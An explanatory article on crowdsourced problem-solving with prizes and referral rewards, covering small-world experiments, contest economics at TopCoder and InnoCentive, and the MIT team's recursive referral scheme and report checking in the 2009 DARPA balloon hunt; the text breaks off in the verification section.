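# Crowdsourced problem-solving with prizes and referral rewards, from the DARPA balloon hunt to AI red-teaming

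## Open calls, prizes and referral rewards

Crowdsourced problem-solving means putting a problem to the public and rewarding whoever solves it, instead of giving the work to an employee or a chosen firm. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word "crowdsourcing" in a 2006 *Wired* article. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes one of his definitions as the most widely accepted. In it, a company or institution takes work that its employees used to do and offers it, by an open call, to "an undefined (and generally large) network of people".

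The best-known example is the DARPA Network Challenge of 2009. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the continental United States and challenged teams to report their locations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) located all ten in under nine hours. It had promised money to the people who spotted balloons and to those who had recruited the spotters. AI developers also use prize contests to find flaws in their own models, which raises the question of whether paying for recruitment would help there too.

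### Open calls and what they pay for

An open call is a public invitation for anyone to solve a problem. An organiser who hires someone must first decide who can probably do the work, then pay that person to do it. In an open call, the solvers select themselves. IEEE's *Crowdsourcing* distinguishes crowdsourcing from ordinary outsourcing by this open, self-selecting pool, and adds that contributions tend to be small pieces that the organiser combines. That describes photo labelling better than a contest, where one entrant may submit the whole solution.

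Hiring is the better choice when the organiser knows what skill the job takes and who has it. But in the balloon hunt, the people best placed to find a balloon were those who happened to be near it, and nobody could have identified them from their CVs. The drawbacks of an open call are that many people may work for nothing and that somebody has to sort through the submissions.

A prize contest is an open call that pays only for results, usually those of the first or best entrants. If the organiser offers $10,000 as a single prize, a person who expects to come fifth has little reason to start, however large the sum. If the organiser splits the money into ranked prizes of, say, $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, more people have a realistic chance of winning something, but first place is worth half as much.

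A bounty is a payment promised for each accepted finding, such as $500 for every flaw reported in a piece of software. Entrants compete only over who reports a given flaw first. The organiser may get twenty findings or none, and cannot know the bill in advance without setting a cap. A flat bounty pays ten times as much for ten easy flaws as for one deep flaw, which encourages entrants to look for easy ones, whereas a single prize for the most serious flaw encourages them to look for deep ones. Bounties suit problems with an unknown number of answers, whereas a single prize is better when there is only one. Many contests combine the two.

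Rewards need not be money. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes how Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives reputation points that bring privileges on the site. According to the survey, a reward influences both whether people take part and how hard they try. An organiser can easily get participation without much effort, or effort from only a few people.

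### Finding a solver through acquaintances

Only people who hear of an open call can answer it. Advertising can help, but it costs money and may attract very few people. Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003) e-mailed a purchased list of addresses to recruit volunteers for *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, and fewer than one person in 200 responded.

Word of mouth is another way to find a solver. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), the MIT balloon team's own paper, gives the example of a natural disaster in which a difficult injury calls for a medical specialist. Perhaps nobody on the spot knows one, but somebody may know a doctor who does. This search through acquaintances works only if a short chain of them exists and the people along it can find the way, even though each sees little beyond their own circle.

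The classic evidence that people can reach a stranger through a chain of acquaintances comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem* (1969), Travers and Milgram reported on 296 volunteers, 196 in Nebraska and 100 in the Boston area. Each received a folder that named a "target person", a stockbroker who worked in Boston and lived in the suburb of Sharon. Volunteers who did not know him were to post the folder to someone they knew on first-name terms who was more likely to know him, and that person got the same instructions. Of the 296 volunteers, 217 posted the folder, and 64 folders reached the stockbroker, through an average of 5.2 intermediaries. Sixteen of those 64 came through one clothing merchant in Sharon.

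The phrase "six degrees of separation" is based on results like this one. The chains that reached the target were short, but 232 of the 296 never reached it. Travers and Milgram offered participants no money or other reward, and at each of the first four steps between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the remaining chains stopped.

Dodds and colleagues repeated Milgram's experiment by e-mail, with more than 60,000 participants and 18 targets in 13 countries, including an archival inspector in Estonia and a veterinarian in the Norwegian army. The lecture slides *Small-world networks* (Dodds, 2024) reprint the main results. Of 24,163 chains, 384 (1.6 per cent) reached their targets. After the first step, about 37 per cent of recipients passed the message on, compared with roughly 75 per cent in Milgram's experiment, and the experimenters blame junk mail for part of the difference. These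 losses compound, so about one chain in 390 survives six steps if 37 per cent of people pass the message on, compared with between one in five and one in six if 75 per cent do.

Dodds, Muhamad and Watts concluded that most chains ended for "lack of interest or incentive, not difficulty". Their better evidence is that the drop-out rate stayed almost constant after the first step. It should have risen with the length of the chain if people further along had no longer known whom to write to. They also asked people who had not acted on a message for a week why they hadn't, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of those contacted answered that they could think of no suitable recipient. That percentage is a share of everyone contacted, and people who ignore one e-mail are likely to ignore the next, so non-response may explain much of why it is so low.

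Confidence seems to have mattered as well. One target, a professor at a prominent American university, received 44 per cent of all completed chains. The drop-out rate was 54 per cent for chains aimed at him, compared with 60 to 68 per cent for the other targets. The experimenters doubt that he was much easier to reach. Most senders had been to college and over half were American, so they may have expected to succeed.

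For anyone designing rewards, the most useful result is that a small increase in people's willingness to take part can have a large effect. According to Dodds's slides, cutting drop-out by 15 per cent would raise the number of completed chains by 800 per cent, though the arithmetic works only if the cut is in percentage points.

People in completed and failed chains also chose recipients for different reasons. In the data from Dodds and colleagues, participants in completed chains chose the next person for having a profession like the target's 37 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent in failed chains. Choosing someone for having a lot of friends was five times as common in failed chains. The popular professor may explain some of this, since nearly half of the completed chains were aimed at him, but the data suggest that a recruiter should consider who is relevant before who is well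 connected.

Another possible explanation for these dead chains is that many pairs of people have no short path between them that anyone could find, and the chains that arrived were the easy cases. Goel, Muhamad and Watts (2009) examined this explanation in *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments*, using 162,328 chains from two e-mail experiments, one of them the 2003 study. They corrected for drop-out, allowing the rate to vary from person to person, and estimate that about half of all chains would arrive within six or seven steps if nobody dropped out. The average is much longer, which means that some people are very hard to reach in this way. An organiser who relies on word of mouth should expect to miss them even with generous rewards.

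*Towards a new social laboratory* (Epstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a search of this kind at Burning Man, an event in the Nevada desert known for its participants' habit of joining in. The results suggest that such a culture, like money, could limit drop-out from a referral chain. Most organisers have no such culture to draw on, so they pay people to take part.

### Referral rewards and recruitment trees

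A referral reward is a payment to the person who recruited the solver. Suppose an organiser sets aside $4,000 for solving a problem. Ann reads the announcement and tells Ben, Ben tells Carla, Carla tells Dev, and Dev solves it. With a prize alone, Carla gets nothing for telling Dev. If she hoped to win, she had a reason to keep quiet, because Dev is a competitor. With a one-step referral reward, Dev might get $2,000 and Carla $1,000, while Ann and Ben still get nothing.

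One-step payment gives Ben a reason to look for people who will solve the problem themselves, but not to tell Carla if she cannot solve it but knows forty engineers. A recursive referral reward fixes this by also paying the recruiter's recruiter, and so on up the chain, in shrinking shares. Dev gets $2,000, Carla $1,000, Ben $500 and Ann $250, and the organiser keeps the last $250. Because each share is half the one before, the total paid stays below $4,000 however long the chain is.

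Pickard and colleagues work through a four-person chain with these sums, because the MIT team used this rule. Dev receives $2,000 whether he heard of the problem from Carla or straight from the organiser, so he gains nothing by cutting her out. He could, however, gain from a fake-identity attack, in which he signs up again under other names and "recruits" himself to collect several shares in the chain.

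To pay anyone besides the solver, the organiser needs a record of who recruited whom, called a recruitment tree. The tree starts with a person who joined without a recruiter, like Ann, and branches wherever someone recruits more than one person. The branching factor is the average number of people each participant recruits. If it stays above one, each generation of recruits is larger than the last until willing people run short. If it stays below one, the generations shrink and recruitment dies out unless the organiser keeps finding new people to start trees.

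Low branching factors are common even when recruiters are rewarded. Pickard and colleagues cite a campaign for an online newsletter that gave subscribers a lottery entry for recommending it to friends. Those who spread the word invited an average of 2.96 people each, of whom 0.26 signed up. If every recruit did equally well, 100 initial subscribers would bring in 26 people, those 26 would bring in about 7, and the total would level off at around 135. The 35 extra subscribers may still justify the reward.

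### Checking what comes in

Verification is checking that a reported solution or finding is real. It is necessary whenever there is a reward, and may be needed even when there isn't. In the 2003 e-mail study, a stranger could have found a target's address with a search engine and written to the target directly, so the experimenters required every recipient, including the target, to confirm that they knew the sender.

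An organiser can sometimes check people's answers without knowing the right one. Liu and Miao describe reCAPTCHA, a web test that also helped to digitise old books. Users typed two distorted words, only one of which the system could already check. If they got that word right, the system also accepted their reading of the other. This method doesn't work for problems that need an expert's judgement, where checking can become a large part of the organiser's work.

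An audit is one of two kinds of AI problem that can be put to a crowd. It is a systematic check of a system against a stated standard, such as equal treatment of groups. For example, an auditor of a program that scores job applications might submit pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. An audit that finds nothing wrong is still a result, provided the auditor tested what the standard covers.

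Red-teaming is trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. For example, if a chatbot should refuse to help with a burglary, red-teamers will try one wording after another until it helps. If it never does, this shows only that these red-teamers did not find a wording that worked in the time they had.

Balloons, shredded documents and chatbots have little in common as problems. Five questions make the contests built around them comparable:

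- Who could solve the problem? It may be anyone who happens to look up at the right moment, or a few hundred specialists.
- How did those people hear of it?
- What did the organiser pay them for: being first, being best, each separate finding, or bringing in somebody else?
- How did anyone check a solution, and how much work was that?
- Who gained from cheating? Rival teams belong in the answer along with the people hoping to be paid.

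## InnoCentive and TopCoder: what more entrants and bigger prizes do

Without a referral reward, a prize has to attract people who can solve the problem and also get them to work on it. These aims can conflict because each additional entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to work hard. But each entrant also gives the organiser one more attempt to choose from. Much of the evidence on which effect is larger comes from TopCoder, which runs programming contests, and InnoCentive, which offers prizes for solving other companies' research problems.

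### Why each entrant does less

The Tullock contest is a standard model of effort in contests. An entrant's chance of winning is their share of all the effort spent, and neither the winner nor the losers get their effort back. If one entrant does $300 worth of work and the others do $700 worth between them, that entrant has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is V, one entrant spends x, and the others together spend Y. The entrant's expected profit is V × x/(x + Y) − x. This is highest when one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

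x = V(n − 1)/n²

For a $10,000 prize, two entrants spend $2,500 each, ten spend $900 each and a hundred spend $99 each. With two entrants, each wins half the time and makes an average profit of $2,500. If one spent $3,500 while the other still spent $2,500, the first entrant's average profit would fall to about $2,333. Spending $1,500 would reduce it to $2,250.

Total effort rises, from $5,000 with two entrants to $9,900 with a hundred. But a hundred people who each do $99 worth of work may not produce one good entry. The model also assumes that entrants are equally able and know how many rivals they have, which is rarely true of an open call.

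### Why the best entry may still improve

Suppose instead that effort doesn't matter and the quality of an entry is pure luck, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n entries is below some level q only if all n are below it, which has probability qⁿ. The expected best is 1 minus the average of qⁿ over all levels, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1). The table shows this expected best on a scale of 0 to 100, next to the effort figures for a $10,000 prize.

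| Entrants | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected best entry, if quality is pure luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 67 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | 91 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | 99 |

Which effect is larger depends on how much luck matters. Suppose every $100 of effort adds one point to an entry, and luck adds anything from 0 to 100 points. The best entry then averages about 92 points with two entrants and about 100 with ten or a hundred. If luck adds only 0 to 10 points, the best entry averages 32 points with two entrants, 18 with ten and 11 with a hundred, so the organiser does best with two. This calculation is rough, because real entrants would adjust their effort to the amount of luck.

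### Which problems suit open entry

Earlier economic models had recommended limiting the number of entrants, in some cases to two. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that this advice fails for many research problems, because the organiser wants one outstanding entry and doesn't care how bad the others are. Their model covers three kinds of problem:

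- Expertise-based problems have predictable solutions that depend on skill and care, such as adapting an industrial process to a new factory.
- Ideation problems depend on the organiser's taste, such as designing a new kind of ring binder.
- Trial-and-error problems have a clear goal, but nobody can tell what will work without testing it. Their example is a pill that reduces grey hair.

If only the best entry matters, open entry is always the right policy in this model for ideation and trial-and-error problems. For expertise-based problems, whether it is right depends on how much entrants' expertise varies, since a larger crowd is more likely to include an expert when expertise varies widely. This result is less secure than the others, because the paper's formula for effort gives every entrant an expected profit of zero, however skilled, and a highly skilled entrant could do better by working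 a little less. If the organiser cares about the average entry, open entry is the wrong policy for all three kinds of problem.

For trial-and-error problems, the number of trials each entrant runs is the result of the Tullock formula divided by the cost of a trial. With a $10,000 prize and trials that cost $100, two entrants run 25 trials each, ten run 9 each, and a hundred run about one each, so the organiser gets 50, 90 or 99 trials in total. Because it makes no difference who runs the trials, more entrants never hurt, but those beyond the first ten add very little.

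Terwiesch and Xu conclude that a contest for a trial-and-error problem beats in-house work only if outsiders can run trials more cheaply than the organiser's own staff. For an ideation problem, a large enough crowd can beat in-house work even when the staff are cheaper, because each entrant brings a different idea. The same can be true of an expertise-based problem if the crowd may include someone far more expert than the staff.

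The case for open entry leaves out the time and money needed for judging. If entries are slow or expensive to check, an organiser may want to limit their number, even if allowing more would improve the best one.

### What a bigger prize buys

In the Tullock contest, doubling the prize doubles each entrant's effort if the number of entrants stays the same, but a bigger prize usually attracts more people. Suppose it costs $100 to read the rules and get started. With a $10,000 prize and ten entrants, each has expected winnings of $1,000 and spends $900 on effort, which leaves exactly enough to cover the cost of starting. An eleventh entrant would make everyone lose money on average.

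If the organiser raises the prize to $40,000, twenty entrants can break even, and each spends $1,900. Four times the money therefore attracts twice as many people, who each work about twice as hard. Terwiesch and Xu find the same square-root relationship for trial-and-error problems.

But extra effort has diminishing returns. At $100 a trial, the larger prize pays for 380 trials instead of 90. In the model, doubling the number of trials always improves the expected best result by the same amount. An organiser who keeps doubling the prize therefore gets roughly the same improvement each time, at twice the previous cost.

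They also compare a single prize with two prizes worth the same total. For ideation and trial-and-error problems, the single prize produces the most effort if entrants don't mind risk. For expertise-based problems, a second prize may help, depending on how expertise is spread among the entrants. Many people do mind risk, especially if they are giving up paid work to enter, which is another reason to split the money.

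The organiser can also pay the winner a share of what the solution earns. In the model, this gets better results than a fixed prize on ideation and trial-and-error problems, because a better entry is more likely to win and earns more if it does. The advantage shrinks as the number of entrants grows.

### TopCoder: the same problem with different numbers of rivals

These predictions are hard to test by comparing large contests with small ones, because large contests may also have bigger prizes, easier problems or more publicity, any of which could affect the results. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) avoided this problem by using TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007.

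TopCoder held contests about once a week, which typically attracted several hundred programmers. The company split them into virtual "rooms" of at most 20 people. Every room in a division got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, but programmers competed mainly against the others in their room, and their rank there determined any cash prize. So many small contests on the same problem ran at once, with different numbers of competitors.

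Room sizes differed partly because the number of programmers rarely divided evenly and some people signed up but didn't appear. These no-shows hadn't seen the problem or the names of their rivals, so neither could have put them off. The variation was therefore close to random. Before 2004 TopCoder sometimes sorted people into rooms by skill, but the researchers adjusted for the skill ratings in each room. Their sample includes only the stronger of TopCoder's two divisions. It has 9,661 observations, each covering one room's results on one of 645 problems.

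An automatic test suite checked each program, and faster correct solutions earned more points. Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, compared with a mean of 283. At that rate, going from 15 to 20 competitors lowers the average by about 23 points, or 8 per cent. The Tullock formula predicts that each entrant's effort falls by 24 per cent over the same range. A good programmer who tries three-quarters as hard may still solve the problem, so points need not fall as much as effort, but both fall as the number of rivals rises.

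Programmers could also attack one another's code after time was up, and the victim of a successful attack lost all the points for that problem. The drop was almost the same, 4.7 points, when Boudreau and colleagues used the scores from before the attacks, so it wasn't simply the result of more rivals making more attacks.

With each additional competitor, the winning score fell by only 0.9 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the score that marks the top tenth of results fell by 9.4 points. Extra competitors made most people do worse, but they also made it more likely that someone would do exceptionally well, and for the winning score these effects roughly cancelled out.

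### Harder-to-predict problems

More entrants should help most when nobody knows which approach will work. Boudreau and colleagues measured this uncertainty by counting the fields of knowledge each problem required, according to TopCoder's labels. About half the problems required only one. In one of these, programmers had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to reach a given distance past the edge of a table. The solution needed one piece of standard mathematics, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

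| Change for each additional competitor | Average score | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems from several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

For problems from one field, extra competitors clearly lowered the winning score. For problems from several fields, the researchers conclude that each extra competitor raised it by 2.2 points, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They show that the effect of an extra competitor differs by 7.7 points between the two kinds of problem, with a standard error of 3.1, but they report no standard error for the 2.2-point gain. If the estimates for the two kinds are independent, that standard error is about 1.9, so the true effect could easily be zero. It is safer to conclude that extra competitors lower the winning score less when a problem is uncertain, and may raise it.

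The number of fields is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Scores did vary more on problems that combined several fields, as expected if the outcome was harder to predict. The highest-rated programmer in the room also seemed less likely to win on those problems, but that result was not statistically significant.

These results provide little evidence about how the size of a cash prize affects performance. Only about a third of the contests offered any cash, and in the contests without cash, each additional competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points, about the same as overall. Programmers were also competing for a public rating, which firms such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to obtain. TopCoder's executives told the researchers that they saw little difference in performance with or without cash. However, the cash prizes were not assigned at random. An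 organiser who cannot offer a rating that employers value may also need to offer money.

Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, so the results cannot show whether two or a thousand would have been better. Everyone also had the same 75 minutes, and "effort" here means how hard people concentrated. In a contest that lasts months, discouraged entrants can stop working, so the loss from adding rivals could be much larger.

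### InnoCentive: who finds the answer

The calculation for the best of many entries assumes that each entry is an independent attempt. If a hundred chemists all try the same method, the organiser gets something closer to one attempt than to a hundred, so it matters how different the entrants are.

InnoCentive typically paid $10,000 to $50,000 for a solution, according to Terwiesch and Xu. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 InnoCentive problems that researchers in the laboratories of 26 firms had failed to solve. More than 12,000 scientists had expressed interest in these problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who submitted solutions, asking how far each problem was from their own field.

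Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat being a woman as a rough measure of social marginality, meaning distance from the scientific establishment, and find that it helped independently of technical distance. They attribute this to outsiders bringing methods that specialists don't think of. In one case they describe, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve what a company had considered a chemical engineering problem.

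But entrants chose which problems to work on. A physicist who has no idea how to solve a chemistry problem will probably ignore it, whereas a chemist may try anyway because it is in their field. The physicists who do enter are then mostly those who have noticed something useful, which would make outsiders look good even if the average outsider were hopeless. Similarly, if women entered only when they were very confident, the women in the contest would be stronger on average than the men. Jeppesen and Lakhani use a statistical model that tries to correct for who chose to take part, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people enter.

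The choice of problems also favours outsiders. Problems reached InnoCentive only after the firms' own specialists had tried the obvious methods and failed. A specialist may well be the better choice for a problem that no specialist has looked at yet.

Even so, an organiser whose specialists are stuck has good reason to announce the problem outside their field. This was part of the case for the referral prize that Duhaime, Bond and colleagues tested in contests for ideas on climate change (*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, 2019). It isn't clear how many more outsiders a bigger prize would attract. TopCoder's programmers also chose whether to enter, so the near-random room sizes show how those who came responded to more rivals, but not who else would have come for twice the money. To find that out, an organiser would have to vary the prize at random across similar problems and record who entered.

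## The DARPA Network Challenge of 2009

Finding a balloon takes little skill or effort, unlike solving a problem on TopCoder or InnoCentive. Anyone who drives past a large red balloon can report it in a minute. But they have to know about the contest and have a reason to report it to a particular team.

### The rules

DARPA announced the contest on 29 October 2009, at a celebration marking 40 years since the first remote log-in on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Teams had just over five weeks to prepare. At 10 am Eastern time on Saturday 5 December, DARPA staff raised ten numbered red balloons, each eight feet across, in public places near roads. The first person or team to submit all ten locations would win $40,000, and there was no second prize. According to CIO's *MIT wins DARPA’s Great Red Balloon Hunt*, coordinates had to be correct to within one arc-minute, which is a little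 over a mile from north to south.

*Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang et al., 2011) describes the contest and compares three of the teams. DARPA planned to take the balloons down at 5 pm local time but was ready to raise them again the next day and to accept entries for up to a week. Teams submitted their guesses on a website, and DARPA, which could check them easily because it knew the locations, told the teams which were correct. A team with nine correct locations could therefore keep those nine and try one candidate after another for the tenth.

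A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the problem "impossible" to solve by conventional methods. In a report on its use of prize money, DARPA (2011) explained that contracts or grants would not have worked, because the contest depended on thousands of people, most of whom had never dealt with the Defense Department.

DARPA (2010) counted 4,367 registrations and 922 entries, and estimated that there were 50 to 100 serious teams. Some accounts mention 4,000 teams, probably because they count each registration as a team. DARPA also estimated that about 350,000 people took part, but this figure includes anyone who knew about the contest and would have reported a balloon.

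The MIT team came from a laboratory that studies how people behave in groups. According to MIT News' *A social network that ballooned*, the team heard about the contest by e-mail on Tuesday 1 December and had a website up by Thursday evening. It won at 6:52:41 pm on Saturday, 8 hours 52 minutes after the launch. A DARPA history page gives the time as under seven hours, but DARPA's time-stamped log of entries (2009) confirms the longer figure.

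### What MIT promised

The team promised to give away the whole $40,000 if it won, at $4,000 a balloon, and would owe nothing if it lost. The first person to send in a balloon's correct coordinates would get $2,000, and the recruiters up the chain would get $1,000, $500, $250 and so on. Whatever remained would go to charity.

Everyone who joined got a personal web link to pass on by e-mail, Facebook or Twitter. The website recorded whose link each new member had used, so the team knew who had recruited whom without having to ask.

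Suppose the chain that leads to a balloon has r people in it. Number them from 1, for the person who joined without a recruiter, to r, for the finder. If the balloon is worth v, the person in position k receives

v/2^(r − k + 1)

In a chain of four, for example, the person in position 1 gets $4,000/2⁴, or $250.

The payments for one balloon add up to

v(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^r) = v(1 − 1/2^r)

The payments for one balloon always total less than the $4,000 set aside for it. A chain of fourteen people, for example, costs $3,999.76, and the person at the top gets 24 cents. Someone whose recruits find several balloons is paid for each, but every balloon has its own $4,000, so the team cannot overspend.

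A person's payment depends only on r − k, the number of steps between that person and the finder, so a finder gains nothing by ignoring the recruiter's link and joining directly. If the team had instead split $4,000 equally among everyone in the chain, the finder in a chain of four would have received $1,000, but could have received all $4,000 by joining directly. MIT avoided this problem by never paying the finder more than half.

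### Why it paid to recruit

Suppose 100 people are looking for the same balloon, and one of them is certain to find it, with each equally likely to do so. If the prize is $4,000 with no referral reward, each person's expected winnings are $40. If one of them tells a friend, 101 people are looking, and the expected winnings fall to $39.60. The recruiter has lost 40 cents, and will lose more if the friend tells other people.

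Under the MIT rule, the finder of a balloon gets $2,000, so a person with a one in 100 chance of finding it has expected winnings of $20. If that person recruits a friend, their own chance falls to one in 101, but they also have a one in 101 chance of earning $1,000 because the friend finds it. Their expected winnings rise to $3,000/101, or about $29.70.

If the friend then recruits two more people, the original recruiter's expected winnings are $4,000/103, or about $38.80. If only the finder and the finder's direct recruiter were paid, they would fall to $29.13, because the two newcomers would compete with the original recruiter without earning them anything. Galen Pickard, a member of the team, told MIT News that if payments stopped after a step or two, people would want to tell others but also to keep them from telling anyone else.

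In general, suppose a person has x₁ direct recruits, those recruits bring in x₂ people, and so on, with n people looking in total. The expected payment is

(v/2)(1 + x₁/2 + x₂/4 + …)/n

This assumes everyone shares one search space, so each new recruit reduces everyone else's chance of finding the balloon. In their preprint, Pickard and colleagues also consider the opposite assumption, that each recruit searches new ground and leaves everyone else's chance unchanged. If each person has a fixed chance of one in 100, recruiting a friend raises the recruiter's expected winnings from $20 to $30 under the MIT rule. With a plain prize, they stay at $40, so there is no reason either to keep quiet or to tell anyone.

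They treat these assumptions as the worst and best cases, and argue that because recruiting pays in both, it should also pay in the cases between them. People helping one another search would fall outside this range, but that would make recruiting even more attractive.

The example slightly understates the reason to recruit under a plain prize, because it leaves out the other teams. Members are paid only if their team wins, and a larger team is more likely to win. In the group of 100, a recruit who raised the team's chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent would more than make up for the 40-cent loss. But each member of a large team has little effect on whether it wins, and the MIT rule gives people a reason to recruit that doesn't depend on this effect.

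One person's best choice could also depend on what everyone else does. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only their own. Pickard and colleagues prove that, in a shared search space, everyone telling all their friends is a Nash equilibrium, provided no recruitment tree contains more than half of the participants.

To see where the half comes from, suppose Ann is the only link to a chain of 60 people, each of whom would tell just the next one. Another 40 people, including Ann, are already looking. If she keeps quiet, her expected winnings are $2,000/40, or $50. If she tells the first person in the chain, 100 people will be looking. Her possible payments from the chain are $1,000, $500, $250 and so on, which add up to almost $2,000. With the $2,000 she would get for finding a balloon herself, her expected winnings are about $4,000/100, or $40, so she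 does better by keeping quiet. If the chain has 40 people and 60 are already looking, she does better by telling, which is still worth $40, while keeping quiet is worth $33.

A single long chain is the worst case for Ann, because most of the newcomers are too far down it to earn her much. If all 60 were her own friends, telling them would make her position worth $620.

An equilibrium in which everyone recruits can leave the recruiters worse off than if nobody had. If each of the original 100 people recruits one friend, there are 200 people looking, and each recruiter's expected reward falls from $20 to $15. But anyone who held back while the rest recruited would expect only about $10 ($2,000/199), so recruiting is still the better choice for each person. The organiser benefits because it gets twice as many searchers for the same money.

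The proof assumes that people tell either all their friends or none. Pickard and colleagues also claim that people who can choose which friends to tell will still tell all of them, as long as their direct and indirect recruits make up no more than a quarter of the participants, but this isn't always true. Suppose there are 1,000 possible participants, and Ann has 125 friends who would tell nobody and one more who would start a chain of 125. Telling everyone makes her position worth $129, but leaving out the last friend makes it worth about $145. In a real contest, nobody would know enough about their friends' friends to work this out.

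### How many people joined

Pickard and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that the team, starting with four people, recruited almost 4,400 in about 36 hours before the launch. Discover's *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt* gives more than 4,600, Tang and colleagues more than 5,000, and DARPA almost 5,400. Some of these higher counts may include people who joined after the balloons went up.

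The team's data contain 4,400 people in 845 recruitment trees, so about one person in five joined without a recruiter. The average tree had about five people, and the largest had 602, roughly one in seven of everyone who joined. The deepest tree had 14 levels. Tang and colleagues give a depth of 15, perhaps because they counted the MIT team itself as a level.

The average branching factor was 0.93, or 0.80 if it includes people who joined without a recruiter and recruited nobody. Pickard and colleagues describe this as close to the tipping point of one. But the average for any finished set of trees is below one, because each tree has one fewer recruit than it has people. Here, about 3,550 recruits divided by 4,400 people gives roughly 0.8. The average therefore cannot show whether recruitment was dying out or still growing when the contest ended. The sign-up times are more informative, with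 bursts during the day on Friday and again on Saturday.

Recruiters and their recruits also tended to live farther apart than a model of friendships on the blogging site LiveJournal would predict. Pickard and colleagues suggest that people tried to recruit distant friends, who would search new areas. Another possible explanation is that people who spread a link on Twitter reach more distant contacts than people who write blogs for their friends.

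According to Tang and colleagues, about one in three tweets that spread news of the team came from outside the United States, so some of the recruiters had no chance of seeing a balloon. A prize only for finding a balloon would have offered them nothing, but under the MIT rule someone in London could earn $1,000 by recruiting a cousin in Memphis who found one.

### The other teams

| Team | Main way of getting reports | People it could draw on | Balloons |
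|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Payments to finders and recruiters | About 4,400 to 5,400 members | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Charity appeal and a prominent website | About 1,400 members | 9 |
| George Hotz | Twitter followers and trades | 35,000 to 50,000 followers | 8 |
| Groundspeak Geocachers | E-mails to an existing community | Several hundred thousand members | 7 |
| Nerdfighters | A video for an existing audience | About 2,000 active searchers | 7 |
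| iSchools | Public data, mainly from Twitter | A handful of active observers | 6 |

The Georgia Tech team promised any winnings to the American Red Cross. Ethan Trewhitt, one of its leaders, explained in Communications of the ACM that the team thought it unfair to pay only those who happened to see a balloon when other members had worked just as hard. Giving the money to charity would also avoid the tax paperwork. The team launched its website about three weeks before the contest. It also asked a shipping company to let its drivers take part, but the company was worried about their safety.

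About 1,400 people joined, but Trewhitt wrote in a later post for Communications of the ACM that most tips came instead from people who had already seen a balloon, talked to the DARPA representative beside it and then searched Google for a team to tell. The team had worked hard to appear near the top of those searches. An organiser can therefore recruit potential finders in advance or be easy to find afterwards. The second approach works only if finders realise that they have found something, and here DARPA's staff told them. Georgia Tech missed only one balloon, in Katy, Texas, which nobody reported to the team.

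MIT also had a famous name and national press coverage, so its payments may not be the main reason it did better. But publicity alone was not enough. A team led by a Harvard Business School graduate claimed almost two million "impressions" through alumni e-mails, tweets and a news story, but reported no balloons. Its leader told DARPA he had put too much effort into marketing and too little into planning for the day of the contest. Another team, Spot Big Red, which offered to pay for reports and confirmations but got no press coverage, found one balloon.

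George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, announced his entry on Twitter an hour before the launch. His followers found four balloons, and he got four more by trading locations with other teams. Each team kept the locations it shared, so a trade brought both closer to finding all ten. But helping a rival was risky because only the first team to finish would be paid.

The iSchools team, from five American universities, recruited observers through mailing lists and social media, but only a handful took part on the day, and they found one balloon. The team found five more from information that people had made public. A rival team had accidentally revealed a sighting of one of these on its website, then tried to cover up the leak by pretending the balloon was in another state. The iSchools analysts worked out who had posted the original report and where that person probably lived,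 then compared the photograph with other pictures of a nearby park in Scottsdale, Arizona. The team paid nobody for reports, but its method depended on other people having a reason to publish what they had seen.

### Sorting true reports from false ones

MIT received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate, according to Tang and colleagues. Pickard told MIT News that about half contained inaccurate data, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Some people had mistaken other red balloons for DARPA's, but rival teams also sent false reports to waste MIT's time, and later told Pickard that they had enjoyed it.

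The team had no time to build an automatic filter and no trusted observers to send out, so its members went through the reports by hand. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Patterns in the reports.** Several people who had seen the same balloon described its position slightly differently, by an address, a crossroads or a landmark. False reports of a balloon often gave exactly the same position each time, which suggested a single source.
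- **Network addresses.** An internet (IP) address gives a rough idea of where a computer is. The team rejected one report of a balloon in Florida because it came from the Los Angeles area.
- **Photographs.** A DARPA employee stood beside every balloon, and each balloon had a DARPA banner, but DARPA hadn't announced these details in advance. Most faked pictures lacked both.

None of these checks was conclusive. Honest people who copied a location from the same web page would also give identical coordinates, and someone in Los Angeles might be passing on what a friend in Florida had seen. The photographs were better evidence early in the day, before people who wanted to fake them had seen a real balloon.

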